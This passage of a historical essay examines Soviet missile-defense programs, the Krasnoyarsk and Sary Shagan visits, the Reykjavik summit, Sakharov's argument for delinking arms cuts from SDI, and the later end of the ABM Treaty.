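| A-235 and A-1035 | D-20 | Follow A-135 and extend protection | Work slowed sharply from 1987 |
| Sambo, later Mozyr | D-20 | Destroy warheads just above missile silos | Never deployed |
| Skif | SK-1000 | Attack satellites with an orbiting laser | Test craft failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped by September |
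| Kaskad and Kamin | SK-1000 | Attack satellites with orbiting interceptors and space mines | Still alive in 1990; probably ended soon after the Soviet breakup |
| Naryad-V | SK-1000 | Attack satellites with interceptors launched from silos | One flight test, in November 1990 |

The decree required the industry to develop the technology for a nationwide defense by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed one, but it did not order deployment. Most of the projects never got beyond paper, so in that sense Moscow did not build its own SDI, although SDI was also a research program and did not produce a working shield.

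The scientists lost in 1985 partly because only the defense industry had a plan ready. Podvig finds that worries about stability played essentially no role, since the industry did not normally consider them. Velikhov's secret study may even have helped the industry, because such skeptical reports still recommended more research. Confrontation was also easier to justify because the United States seemed like it might abandon the SALT II limits.

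The programs declined for several reasons, and the history of Skif shows that diplomacy was one of them. In 1985 the leadership ordered the industry to launch a test craft early, even if only a mockup. After Reagan and Gorbachev argued about testing in space at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, a Soviet commission canceled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment, and a software error then kept the craft out of orbit. Podvig thinks this failure probably spared Moscow a diplomatic embarrassment.

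The ground-based programs had technical problems as well. The military had asked for performance that the engineers could not reach, and 1987 estimates gave the Moscow system a much smaller role than earlier estimates had. The coming treaty on intermediate-range missiles would also eliminate the Pershing II, which the Moscow system was supposed to intercept.

Moscow officially adopted an asymmetric response in 1987. The Politburo had asked for faster work on countermeasures two days after the Reykjavik summit, and it got two programs the following summer. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help missiles get through an American defense. One design gave the largest Soviet missile eight separate second stages, so that a space-based laser would face eight targets instead of one early in the flight. Kontseptsiya-R would attack the American satellites. Soviet officials estimated that it would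 cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000.

This was essentially the policy that Sagdeev and Kokoshin had recommended, and Podvig believes that it gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions. The CSS had made the case early and in public, and Velikhov could repeat it to Gorbachev. But missile designers already knew about decoys, and some of the countermeasure projects had begun by 1984. The scientists' advice did not keep Moscow from starting D-20 and SK-1000, though it probably made them easier to abandon once Gorbachev wanted an agreement.

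The scientists have a stronger claim to have influenced policy in the years before SDI, when the leadership rejected a proposal for orbiting interceptors after a review in which Velikhov took part. There was no American program to justify that proposal, whereas in 1985 Soviet industry could argue that it had to keep up with Reagan.

### The charge of propaganda

From the beginning, Americans suspected with good reason that the CSS was part of a Soviet campaign against SDI. Its members criticized American weapons and said nothing about Soviet ones, and the summary of its 1983 study praises the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The CSS belonged to a state academy and included the foreign minister's son.

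Stone's diary gives examples of the pressure. In Tbilisi he discovered that the discussions were being broadcast live on the radio without his delegation's agreement. He objected, and after a second complaint his hosts turned off the equipment and apologized. The hosts repeatedly encouraged the Americans to speak to the press. Velikhov said the Soviets did not know how to reach a wider audience, so their American colleagues would have to do it. When Stone and von Hippel raised Sakharov's exile, Anatoly Gromyko, the foreign minister's son, walked out.

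Von Hippel answered the charge in January 1984. He acknowledged that the talks favored the Soviet position because both sides knew far more about American weapons. The CSS worked out its calculations from basic physics, but when it discussed particular weapons it could refer to Western journals such as the American trade magazine *Aviation Week*, which had no Soviet equivalent. The discussions therefore lent some support to the Soviet claim that Moscow only reacted to American weapons. But he thought the leaders of the CSS were serious about arms control and about telling the Soviet public how terrible a nuclear war would be. Kapitza had a popular science program on television, and propaganda aimed at the Soviet public could also affect the leadership.

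Podvig offers stronger evidence that the Soviet scientists were sincere than von Hippel could have offered at the time. Podvig considers it almost certain that Velikhov's secret report for the Military-Industrial Commission reached nearly the same technical conclusions as the public CSS studies. A government does not need propaganda in a classified report to its own weapons planners, so Velikhov and his colleagues probably believed what they told the Americans about lasers.

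The CSS's silence about Soviet programs was more damaging. American officials had some reason to worry about what the Soviet Union was building, and the CSS gave them no information to judge it by. The Soviet leadership secretly approved D-20 and SK-1000 in July 1985, while Soviet scientists continued to present space-based missile defense as an American idea.

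## Visits that tested American fears about Soviet missile defense, 1987 and 1989

Because Soviet scientists kept silent about their own country's programs, the American public heard about Soviet missile defense mainly from the Pentagon. In 1987 and 1989 Velikhov, by then an adviser to Gorbachev, arranged for some Americans to visit two places that the Pentagon had presented as evidence of a Soviet Star Wars: a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. He organized the visits with Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

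At both the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Sary Shagan test range, the visitors found much less than the Pentagon had described. But some of them were too generous to the Soviets in judging whether the radar was legal. Secret Soviet papers also show that in 1987 Sary Shagan had another, far more powerful laser, which the visitors did not report seeing.

### What the Pentagon claimed

The Pentagon's glossy annual booklet, *Soviet Military Power*, helped it win support in Congress for Reagan's military budget. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) quotes the 1985 edition's claim that the Soviets had "two ground-based lasers that are capable of attacking ...". An artist's drawing showed a white beam rising into space from a domed building at Sary Shagan, the main Soviet test center for missile defense. The caption said that lasers there could already be used against satellites and might later be used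 against missiles.

The United States had discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar by satellite in July 1983, when it was about half built. The Pentagon suspected it was for battle management, which means working out where each incoming warhead will land and assigning interceptors to it. Large radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defense, so a new one might be the first visible sign that the Soviets were preparing to defend the whole country. Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle said such radars "constitute the foundation" of any territorial defense.

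CIA analysts did not share the fear that the American visitors tested in 1987. In a June 1986 report, they assessed the radar as an early-warning station, meant to detect an attack and not to direct interceptors. They concluded that the Soviets were closing a gap in their warning network, and had put the radar in the wrong place because doing so saved money and kept it near transportation. The report stayed secret until 2000, but The New York Times had already reported some of the disagreement in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986).

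### The treaty's rule on radars

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar can serve both early warning and missile defense. A radar on the coast that faces out to sea gives early warning, but it cannot track warheads that have flown past it toward targets inland. A radar deep inside the country can look across the homeland and track warheads as they come down. Each government could check the rule from space, since satellite photographs show where a radar stands and which way it faces, though not what its operators intend to do with it.

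The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 465 miles from the Soviet border and pointed northeast, across Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. They also accused the United States of building new early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, while the Americans said they were only modernizing old ones. In October 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States canceled its plans for those two sites, but the Americans refused.

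### Krasnoyarsk, September 1987

Cochran suggested that the NRDC bring members of Congress and journalists to see the radar, and Velikhov got permission. The group included three Democratic congressmen (Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody) and four congressional staff members. In early September 1987 they spent about four hours in the two unfinished buildings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete.

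The visitors saw no sign of hardening against nuclear explosions. Several took this as strong evidence against the Pentagon's theory that the structure was a battle-management radar, which would have to keep working while warheads and interceptors exploded around it. But Moody pointed out in *A visit to Krasnoyarsk*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, that an early-warning radar should also be hardened and have its own power supply, which this one seemed to lack too. The absence of hardening therefore did little to show which kind of radar it was.

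The antenna was better evidence. This type of radar sends and receives through many small elements, whose spacing depends on the wavelength. Von Hippel and colleagues explain that the spacing at Krasnoyarsk implied a wavelength too long for battle management. Longer waves locate a target less precisely, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere interfere with them more. The Soviets could have hardened the walls or installed generators later, but changing the wavelength would have meant replacing much of the radar.

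The visit also weakened the Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Moody wrote that it had the wrong frequency for that purpose and did not face the best direction. He thought early warning fit the location best. Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, agreed but thought the radar would be poor even at early warning.

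The quality of the construction embarrassed the hosts. A staff member told a reporter that the work was "shoddy", and Velikhov complained to Cochran that it was like inviting a guest home and having the guest tell the newspapers that the bathroom was dirty. Von Hippel and Kurokawa tell the story in *Citizen Scientist* (2021).

*Radar enigma*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that neither the poor workmanship nor the lack of hardening proved anything. Soviet tanks were crude too, but they worked, and even a mediocre radar might be good enough after a Soviet first strike (the second row of the table in the first section). This is a fair answer to the visitors who relied on the state of the concrete, but it does not address the wavelength. The commentary also went too far, because if a bad radar is as suspicious as a good one, nothing visitors find in the building can count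 against the theory.

The State Department's spokesman, Charles Redman, called the visit "a small but welcome step" toward openness but said it did not change the American conclusion that the radar violated the treaty. He noted that the Soviets wanted good publicity before a meeting of foreign ministers the following week. Some of the visitors had said that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" because it was unfinished. Redman's position was stronger, because the treaty's rule depended on where the radar stood and which way it faced, which finishing it would not change.

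Von Hippel and Kurokawa say that the trip reduced American concerns about the radar. If so, it had little effect in the Senate. On 16 September, about a week after the group came home, the Senate repeated its demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar. A memo to Reagan in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* shows that in 1988 about twenty senators, including the Republican leader Bob Dole, still thought the radar was probably for battle management.

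### The Soviet admission

Officials in Moscow knew before the visit that the radar broke the treaty. Central Committee adviser Katayev (1986; spelled Kataev in Podvig) wrote in an internal note in December that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward over Soviet territory. He added that the Americans had not accepted the Soviets' "numerous explanations" about space tracking.

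In October 1987 Gorbachev told George Shultz, the secretary of state, that the Soviet Union would stop building the radar for a year. Shultz answered that only dismantling it would be enough. A month later, the five senior officials who managed Soviet arms control policy, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, recommended that Moscow keep trying to get something in return for giving up the radar. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the Americans threatened to declare the radar a "material breach", which could have given them legal grounds to suspend or leave the treaty.

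Shevardnadze finally admitted the violation in a speech to the Soviet legislature in October 1989. While Moscow was promoting new agreements based on the ABM Treaty, he said, "there stood the station, the size of an Egyptian pyramid", violating it. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw* (1989) reports that he said the government had needed four years to establish the violation. Hoffman rightly calls such claims dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the recommendation of November 1987. The Soviets then tore the radar down.

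Hoffman treats the admission as one result of Velikhov's campaign for openness. Velikhov probably did make the admission easier, because the claim that the radar was for space tracking was hard to maintain after Americans had photographed every floor they could reach. But the United States had refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone, and Gorbachev badly wanted that treaty. That pressure would probably have led to the admission even without the visit.

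The radar was an early-warning station, as the CIA and most of the visitors thought, but the Americans who feared it were also partly right, because the Soviets had knowingly built it where the treaty did not allow one. In a letter to Physics Today, one critic complained that von Hippel's account of the period does not stress that the violation was deliberate. This matters because a government that would break a treaty to save money on a radar might also break it for a stronger reason, and examining the antenna could not have reassured the Americans that it wouldn't.

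### Why Moscow first refused to open Sary Shagan

Velikhov had wanted the visits to start with the lasers. In *Reference note*, a memo to the Central Committee dated 7 February 1987, he proposed that Gorbachev invite five to eight American scientists and journalists to see the buildings in the Pentagon's drawing. He wrote that the equipment there tracked satellites and was thousands of times too weak to destroy one. He hoped that exposing one false American claim would have large political consequences while the Reagan administration was using such claims to justify leaving the ABM Treaty.

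Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was evenly torn over the proposed visit. The commander of air defense opposed it because the Americans might guess his future plans. Central Committee staff also objected in *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (National Security Archive). They wrote that the ruby lasers looked like "a museum item" and predicted that visitors would accuse the Russians of showing "old stuff" while hiding their real achievements. Their main objection was that they saw no reason for the Soviet Union to prove that it lacked a way to counter SDI. The Pentagon's exaggeration helped its budget, but it also made Soviet technology look stronger than it was, and these officials saw no reason to correct it.

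The leadership rejected the proposal on 12 February. Velikhov did not get permission until the summer of 1989.

### Sary Shagan, July 1989

Ten Americans, including Cochran, von Hippel, three congressmen and reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, spent about three hours at the site on 8 July 1989. The group had no laser expert because the Soviets had confirmed the visit only after it arrived in the country. American intelligence officials later confirmed from the photographs that this was the place in the Pentagon's drawing.

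The visitors found two laser systems that shared a beam director, the device that aims the light at the sky. One was a set of 19 ruby lasers of 5 watts each, about 100 watts in all. The other was a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, similar to those factories use for cutting and welding. Only 1 or 2 kilowatts of its light reached the beam director after traveling through a tunnel and off several mirrors, according to *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989). The United States was testing a one- to two-megawatt laser at White Sands, New Mexico, which was at least 50 times as powerful as the carbon dioxide laser at its source.

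In a report printed with Velikhov's 1989 article, von Hippel calculated that the beam could not have hurt a satellite. Light spreads as it travels, and infrared light leaving an opening only 30 centimeters wide spreads quickly. At an altitude of 300 kilometers, even a perfect beam would be more than ten meters across. If all 20 kilowatts reached that altitude, the center of the beam would be only about a tenth as intense as sunlight, which satellites withstand constantly.

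The mirrors were the best evidence that the Soviets had not hidden a stronger laser behind a wall. Light from any such laser could have reached the beam director only by way of one small, uncooled mirror. Outside air also blew dust onto the optics, and a powerful beam would have heated each speck until it burned through the reflective coating.

The engineers said they used the site to track aircraft a few times a week. They had also tried to track a satellite fitted with a special reflector, most recently in August 1988, without lasting success. Their computer used punch cards. About a kilometer away, the visitors saw an empty underground hall some 70 meters long, which the Soviets had built around 1970 for a powerful laser driven by explosions and then abandoned. Von Hippel and Kurokawa suggest that American intelligence may have thought this project was still active.

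When the NRDC later showed the photographs to experts from the American military laboratories, one of them exclaimed, "Toys!" The Pentagon disagreed. "There is no change in our estimate," a spokesman told reporters four days after the visit. He said the group's videotape "just confirms what we have been saying" and that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989) reported that the Pentagon was then asking for $94.5 million for similar American weapons and citing the Soviet threat as a reason. The Pentagon might have had evidence about other lasers, but it is hard to see how the videotape could have confirmed its claim.

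### What the hosts could have hidden

Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, called the visit a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger program. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, added that the Soviets could have removed anything they did not want Americans to see in the two years after Velikhov's first proposal.

Both objections can be checked against Soviet papers from February 1987. Officials wrote these papers for their own leaders, so they had no reason to play down what the range contained. The papers count against Benford because they describe low-power, obsolete equipment at the satellite-tracking and laser-aiming sites, much like what the visitors saw, although the details differ (for example, 49 ruby beams instead of 19). The officials who opposed the visit argued that it would be embarrassing, but they would have had a much stronger argument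 if a powerful weapon had been there in 1987.

Gaffney's objection is much stronger. The CPSU Central Committee's *About the proposal of comrade Y. P Velikhov* (1987) lists a third system at the range, Omega-2M, with a gas laser of about 0.7 megawatts, 35 times the power of the strongest laser the visitors described. It was for air defense, and the staff wrote that it had nothing to do with satellites or missiles, so it was not the weapon in the Pentagon's drawing. But a visitor who concluded that the Soviets had no powerful lasers at Sary Shagan would have been wrong, though von Hippel did not claim this. He reported that CIA analysts had told the group about a possible "facility B" elsewhere on the range, and he mentioned another suspicious site in the mountains near Dushanbe.

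The same papers describe plans that photographs could not have revealed. The Soviets intended to build an experimental module of an anti-satellite system called Gamma at Sary Shagan by 1991, and the research programs D-20 and SK-1000 were also under way. Although the Pentagon was wrong about what the lasers in its drawing could do, it was right that the Soviets wanted anti-satellite weapons.

Official inspections also began in these years. In December 1987 American government inspectors photographed two other disputed radars, one near Moscow and one at Gomel. Two years later, Yuri Nazarkin, the chief Soviet negotiator on space and defense, led a delegation to see Alpha, an SDI laser in California. The United States had never before let Soviet officials examine an SDI project, and both governments wanted to show that a treaty could include such inspections. The hosts still decided what to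 show, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Officials Arrive to Tour Laser Facility* (1989) reported that the Soviets would see the laser and its vacuum chamber but not see the laser fire.

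## How Moscow stopped insisting on limits to SDI, and what lasted

In October 1986 the Soviet Union offered to halve its long-range nuclear forces and give up its medium-range missiles in Europe, on condition that the United States keep SDI in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the whole offer lapsed. Fourteen months later he and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles and put no limits on SDI. Soviet scientists had helped by persuading Gorbachev that SDI was easy to counter. But they had told him so before October 1986, and the main change after that was in his judgment of how to get a treaty with Washington.

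### Why the Soviets linked missile cuts to SDI

Linkage was the Soviet condition that cuts in offensive missiles depend on limits on missile defense. The fewer missiles a country keeps, the more of its retaliation a given defense can stop. A country that agrees to deep cuts while its rival remains free to build a defense may therefore give up its ability to retaliate. Americans had raised the same problem at Dubrovnik in 1963, when the Soviets wanted to combine a minimum umbrella with city defenses.

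This argument applies only to long-range missiles. Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe could not reach the United States, so cutting them would not make an American shield more effective. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in Geneva in November 1985 to speed up work on an interim agreement on these missiles, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which Reagan signed. In it, he complained that the Soviets had since tied everything into one package that had "as its focus killing" SDI.

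The package was also a bargain between Gorbachev and his own military. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces the package to a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons that Marshal Akhromeyev and a few General Staff experts had prepared in secret in 1985. The Soviet Defense Ministry accepted the loss of its medium-range missiles only because the same package would limit SDI. Gorbachev would be breaking that bargain if he agreed to give up the missiles without limits on SDI.

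### Reykjavik

American officials expected little from the Reykjavik summit. *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of documents from both governments (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006), shows that one of the National Security Council's Soviet experts predicted Reagan might have to "smoke" Gorbachev out. Gorbachev instead arrived with an offer to cut strategic weapons by half and remove all Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years.

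They could not agree on what the treaty allowed in the meantime. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reykjavik*, the Soviets wanted to amend it to permit only laboratory research on missile defense, while the Americans wanted an explicit understanding that it also permitted developing and testing Reagan's space-based system. Secretary of State Shultz told reporters that the Soviets were trying to change the treaty, not interpret it. He was right that the text did not confine research to laboratories, but it banned developing and testing space-based defenses, so the American reading departed from the text at least as much as the Soviet proposal did.

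In his last offer, Reagan proposed that both countries comply strictly with the treaty for ten years while continuing the "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty", according to the Soviet record (National Security Archive, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, 1986). The two sides disagreed about what the treaty permitted, so if Gorbachev had accepted, he would have been either agreeing to the American interpretation or postponing the dispute.

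Reagan saw SDI as insurance for a world without missiles, like keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. He used the comparison so often that Gorbachev complained it was the tenth time. Reagan also offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him because the United States would not even share milking machines.

Arbatov, who had attended the SADS meeting of December 1967 and led the Soviet side of the Dartmouth arms control group, was in the all-night session of military experts. He told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that the Soviets could not accept the American plan because it required "an exceptional level of trust". This was the same answer Wiesner had given Arbatov's colleagues in 1967, when he told them that no responsible government could rest its security on trust.

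Gorbachev's scientists had already advised him that decoys and extra warheads could cheaply defeat SDI, even if it worked. He had told the Politburo in March 1986 to "stop being afraid of SDI". Yet he let the largest arms agreement in history fail because of a dispute over where the Americans could test SDI. On 30 October the Politburo discussed a softer position that would allow tests in the air and at ranges on the ground, but not in space. A ban on tests in space would still have crippled a defense that had to work there, so Savranskaya and Blanton go too far when they think that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms.

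### Sakharov's case against the package

Gorbachev let Andrei Sakharov return to Moscow from exile in December 1986. Two months later, Sakharov spoke at an international scientists' forum that Velikhov and von Hippel had organized. He called on the Soviet government to "untie the package" and stop making arms reductions conditional on limits to SDI. *Time* published his speeches, and he set out the full argument in *Of Arms and Reforms*.

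He began with the weakness of SDI, which he called a "Maginot line in space", and listed much the same countermeasures as the Committee of Soviet Scientists had.

Sakharov then rejected an argument that had worried both sides since the 1960s, that a leaky defense could still stop a weakened retaliation. He said that a first strike would not necessarily weaken the retaliation very much, and that most of the flaws that made SDI useless against a full attack would also make it useless against a small one. The second point is only partly right, because surviving missiles can carry decoys, but a country with few missiles left cannot overwhelm a defense with numbers. The first point depends on how many missiles survive. Sakharov himself thought the vulnerability of silo missiles was the real danger, because one accurate American missile with several warheads could destroy several Soviet missiles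 in their silos. He wanted both countries to cut silo missiles first and, where necessary, replace them with mobile ones.

Finally, he compared what would happen with and without the package:

- If the Soviets kept it, the arms race would continue and the Americans would certainly deploy SDI.
- If they dropped it, cuts would begin and SDI would probably lose support. He thought that Congress was unlikely to pay for deployment under those conditions.
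- If they dropped it and the Americans deployed SDI anyway, the Soviets could stop the cuts, build mobile missiles and attack the American stations. This would cost about as much as keeping the package.

On these assumptions, dropping the package could hardly leave the Soviet Union worse off. A Soviet general might have objected that missiles take years to build, so a country that had already scrapped half its force could be in danger before it caught up. Sakharov would presumably have replied that orbiting stations also take years to build, and that everyone would see them going up.

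Jeremy Stone, who visited Sakharov with von Hippel three days before the forum, had brought a two-page paper with a similar argument, which Sakharov called "very reasonable". In his report on the trip in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1987), Stone recorded a distinction that he and Sakharov worked out together. Under "negotiating" linkage, the Soviet position, there could be no agreement on cuts without an agreement on SDI. Under "action" linkage, the cuts would start at once and stop only if the other side took a specific step, which for Sakharov was deploying SDI and for Stone was violating the traditional interpretation of the ABM Treaty.

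### Which scientists defended linkage

Sakharov wrote that Velikhov and Kokoshin had argued at length against "some of my ideas", but he did not specify which ones. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) reports that Soviet nuclear strategists at the forum, whom it does not identify, heavily criticized Sakharov for wanting to separate SDI from missile cuts. Taken together, the two accounts suggest that Velikhov and Kokoshin probably defended the package linking the two. They may also have been attacking Sakharov's plan to cut Soviet silo missiles first, under which their own country would have lost much more than the United States.

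If Velikhov did defend linkage, it was odd, because he had done as much as anyone to convince Gorbachev that SDI would not work, which removed the best reason for linkage. He may have thought it was still useful as pressure on Washington. Unlike Sakharov, he also had a position to protect. As an adviser to Gorbachev speaking in public two weeks before any change of policy, he could hardly have opposed the official line, even if he was opposing it in private.

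Stone and von Hippel, the Americans closest to the Soviet scientists, sided with Sakharov. He and his wife, Elena Bonner, thanked them warmly, which Stone attributed to a fear that Sakharov would be isolated. Jerome Wiesner, who had argued with the Soviets about first strikes in 1967, told the forum that people now paid too much attention to first strikes and too little to accidents.

Few Soviet citizens learned of the disagreement. *Pravda* reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but omitted his criticism of the package.

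### What the Politburo decided

Other Americans were making the same point to the Soviet military. Early in 1987 a group that included Kissinger and General David Jones told Akhromeyev that no further progress was possible while the Soviets insisted on a package, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Kissinger and Jones did not favor nuclear disarmament, and they objected to much of what Gorbachev had proposed at Reykjavik. Their advice may have carried more weight because they were not trying to stop SDI.

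On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memo urging him to separate the issues. His main argument was that Reagan had less than two years left in office and the Republican right was strong, so if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons with this president, he had to sign one on medium-range missiles soon. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

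The decision was much narrower than the one Sakharov had asked for, though von Hippel writes that the Soviet leadership endorsed his view within two weeks. Sakharov wanted Moscow to agree to cuts in long-range missiles without insisting on limits to SDI. The Politburo dropped that condition only for medium-range missiles, which was easier because the reasoning behind it had never applied to them.

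At the Washington summit in December 1987, the Soviets agreed to keep negotiating strategic cuts even though the two governments had settled nothing about SDI. *START Without SDI Limits* (1987), in the newsletter Spacewatch, described this as leaving Congress and the White House to fight over SDI between themselves. The Soviets did not formally stop making a strategic treaty conditional on an agreement about space weapons until September 1989.

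### Why Gorbachev gave way

Podvig's Soviet documents help test the explanations if the two steps are considered separately. He credits countermeasure programs with giving Soviet leaders confidence, but those programs did not reach the Defense Council until July 1987. His explanation therefore fits December 1987 well but fits February rather badly, because the plans were still unfinished then. In February Gorbachev had only the scientists' general assurance that countermeasures would be cheap. He later wrote that a tenth of what the Americans spent would be enough, a more cautious figure than the 1 or 2 percent in the Committee of Soviet Scientists' study.

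The scientists' advice therefore explains why Gorbachev could safely give up linkage, but not the timing. Savranskaya and Blanton credit Velikhov and Sagdeev with helping to ease his fear of SDI, but think the trust built at two summits may have mattered more.

The best evidence of Sakharov's influence is Gorbachev's own account. In *Perestroika*, published later in 1987, Gorbachev wrote that he had discussed the forum with the Politburo, "and we decided to make a major new compromise". Von Hippel had also summarized Sakharov's recommendations in a speech in front of Gorbachev at the Kremlin. But Gorbachev was writing partly for foreign readers, who would be pleased to hear that an "international intellectual elite" had moved him, and the passage does not name Sakharov. The journalist Frances FitzGerald credits Sakharov's speech with "breaking the spell" of the package. Savranskaya and Blanton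 reply that Gorbachev's internal papers point to other people, above all Yakovlev.

The KGB had recorded the conversation in Sakharov's apartment and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript, on which someone underlined passages. The ones von Hippel lists concern the yield and weight of warheads, the Soviet dependence on silos and Sakharov's chances of traveling abroad. If Gorbachev did the underlining, von Hippel's list suggests that he was interested in the information about the nuclear balance rather than the argument about SDI.

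Congress more plausibly explains the second step than the first. Von Hippel points out that Congress limited SDI to research and rejected the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty, which made the program look less threatening. Senator Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan that SDI would lose much of its funding if he tested a space-based defense. But in January 1987 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, had called for early deployment of a first version of SDI, with some interceptors in space. In the weeks before the Politburo's decision, a nervous Soviet reader of the American press could easily have concluded that SDI was becoming more dangerous. Sakharov was betting that Congress would restrain the program later, and by December that looked like a good bet.

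Soviet internal politics explains why Moscow took so long to stop insisting on limits to SDI better than it explains why Moscow stopped. The military thought that Gorbachev was giving in to Reagan, but at first nobody wanted to oppose him openly. The main fight came in April, when he agreed to include the Oka, a new short-range missile, in a treaty covering ranges of 500 kilometers or more, although the Soviets had tested it only to 400. He kept Akhromeyev out of the room when he agreed to this. Marshal Sokolov, the defense minister, called the concession a "state crime". In May a young West German landed a small plane next to Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with a more loyal man.

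The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated about 2,700 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviets had to destroy far more missiles than the Americans, but the Americans gave up the Pershing II, which had worried the Soviet military more than SDI in 1983 and which Gorbachev had described as "a gun pressed to our temple". Gorbachev got rid of this deployed weapon by dropping his demand for limits on a missile defense that did not exist. Of all the Soviet moves described here, this one comes closest to giving up a stated position to deal with an underlying fear.

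### The claim that SDI won the Cold War

Some of Reagan's admirers hold that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a race it could not afford, forcing it to make concessions and finally give up. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, makes a milder claim in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the program played some role in the end of the Cold War and the Soviet breakup.

This argument has some merit. Gorbachev made his largest offers when he was trying to stop SDI, and Reagan eventually got the treaty on medium-range missiles essentially on the terms he had proposed in 1981, without giving up anything on SDI. He might have got more by trading SDI away at Reykjavik, but his refusal to do so did not prevent that treaty.

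Podvig's documents count heavily against the stronger claim. The Soviets did not change their positions on offensive weapons to get limits on SDI, as they should have if SDI had driven them back to the negotiating table in 1985. He finds no sign that they ever considered trading missiles for such limits. They wanted cuts for other reasons, regarded SDI as an obstacle and were prepared to wait until the United States reconsidered. The Soviet response to SDI also did not strain the economy much. The expensive projects were older than SDI, most of the new ones stayed on paper, and officials did not seriously discuss moving money to civilian needs until about 1988, after they had settled their response.

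Podvig concludes that SDI mostly hindered arms control and strengthened the people in Moscow who profited from the arms race. Reykjavik supports him, since without SDI the two leaders would have had no obvious reason to leave without an agreement. But his main source is the papers of an official who dealt with the defense industry, which are excellent evidence about programs and budgets and weaker evidence about what Gorbachev felt when he repeatedly told Reagan that SDI could be part of a first strike. SDI could have frightened him without appearing in a ministry's plans. If it did, the fear made him keep insisting that arms cuts depend on limits to SDI, and he dropped that demand as the fear faded, so the fear did not produce the concession.

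### The end of the ABM Treaty

Moscow gave up "negotiating linkage" but kept something very like Stone and Sakharov's "action linkage." In June 1991, shortly before the two countries signed the START treaty on strategic weapons, the Soviet government declared that it could be justified in leaving START if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty or seriously violated it.

Reagan's immediate successors did not share his enthusiasm for missile defense, but the program still received about $5 billion a year after the Cold War. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea and Iran could have intercontinental missiles within five years. Rumsfeld became George W. Bush's secretary of defense in 2001, and that December Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the ABM Treaty. The United States left in June 2002 and soon doubled its spending on missile defense.

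Burr, writing a few weeks before the announcement, describes the Bush administration's two main reasons for leaving the treaty. The administration believed the country needed protection from new missile powers such as North Korea and Iraq, and it regarded the treaty as a Cold War relic that prevented this. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said that practically any defense not based on the ground would violate the treaty, much as the Soviets had argued at Reykjavik. Bush's officials accepted the treaty's limits and withdrew from it, whereas Reagan's lawyers had stretched its text to permit SDI.

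The argument about small countries had some merit. The case against missile defense at Udaipur concerned two rivals who could each afford to overwhelm the other's defense, and North Korea could not afford to overwhelm an American one. By 2017, as von Hippel concedes, the North Korean threat had become real, although the Iranian and Iraqi ones had not. But a defense against North Korea is also a defense against every other country. Shchukin had asked the Americans in 1967 how a defense could be thick enough to be worth building and thin enough not to disturb the balance, and nobody had found a good answer since.

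President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. His response was close to what Sakharov had recommended in 1987. But Russia also responded by announcing that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force. The treaty would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which Sakharov had thought the most dangerous. Russia also returned to the Soviet countermeasures. In February 2004 it tested a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defenses and presented it as an answer to the American plans. The project had begun in 1987 under the name Albatros.

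By 2016 Putin was citing American missile defense as a main reason for not negotiating further cuts, and China was adding intercontinental missiles partly because it feared for its ability to retaliate. Von Hippel calls this "relinking". He has opposed missile defense for decades, and both governments had other reasons to want their missiles. However, these worries match the third premise at Udaipur, that a government will add weapons if it sees its rival build a defense.

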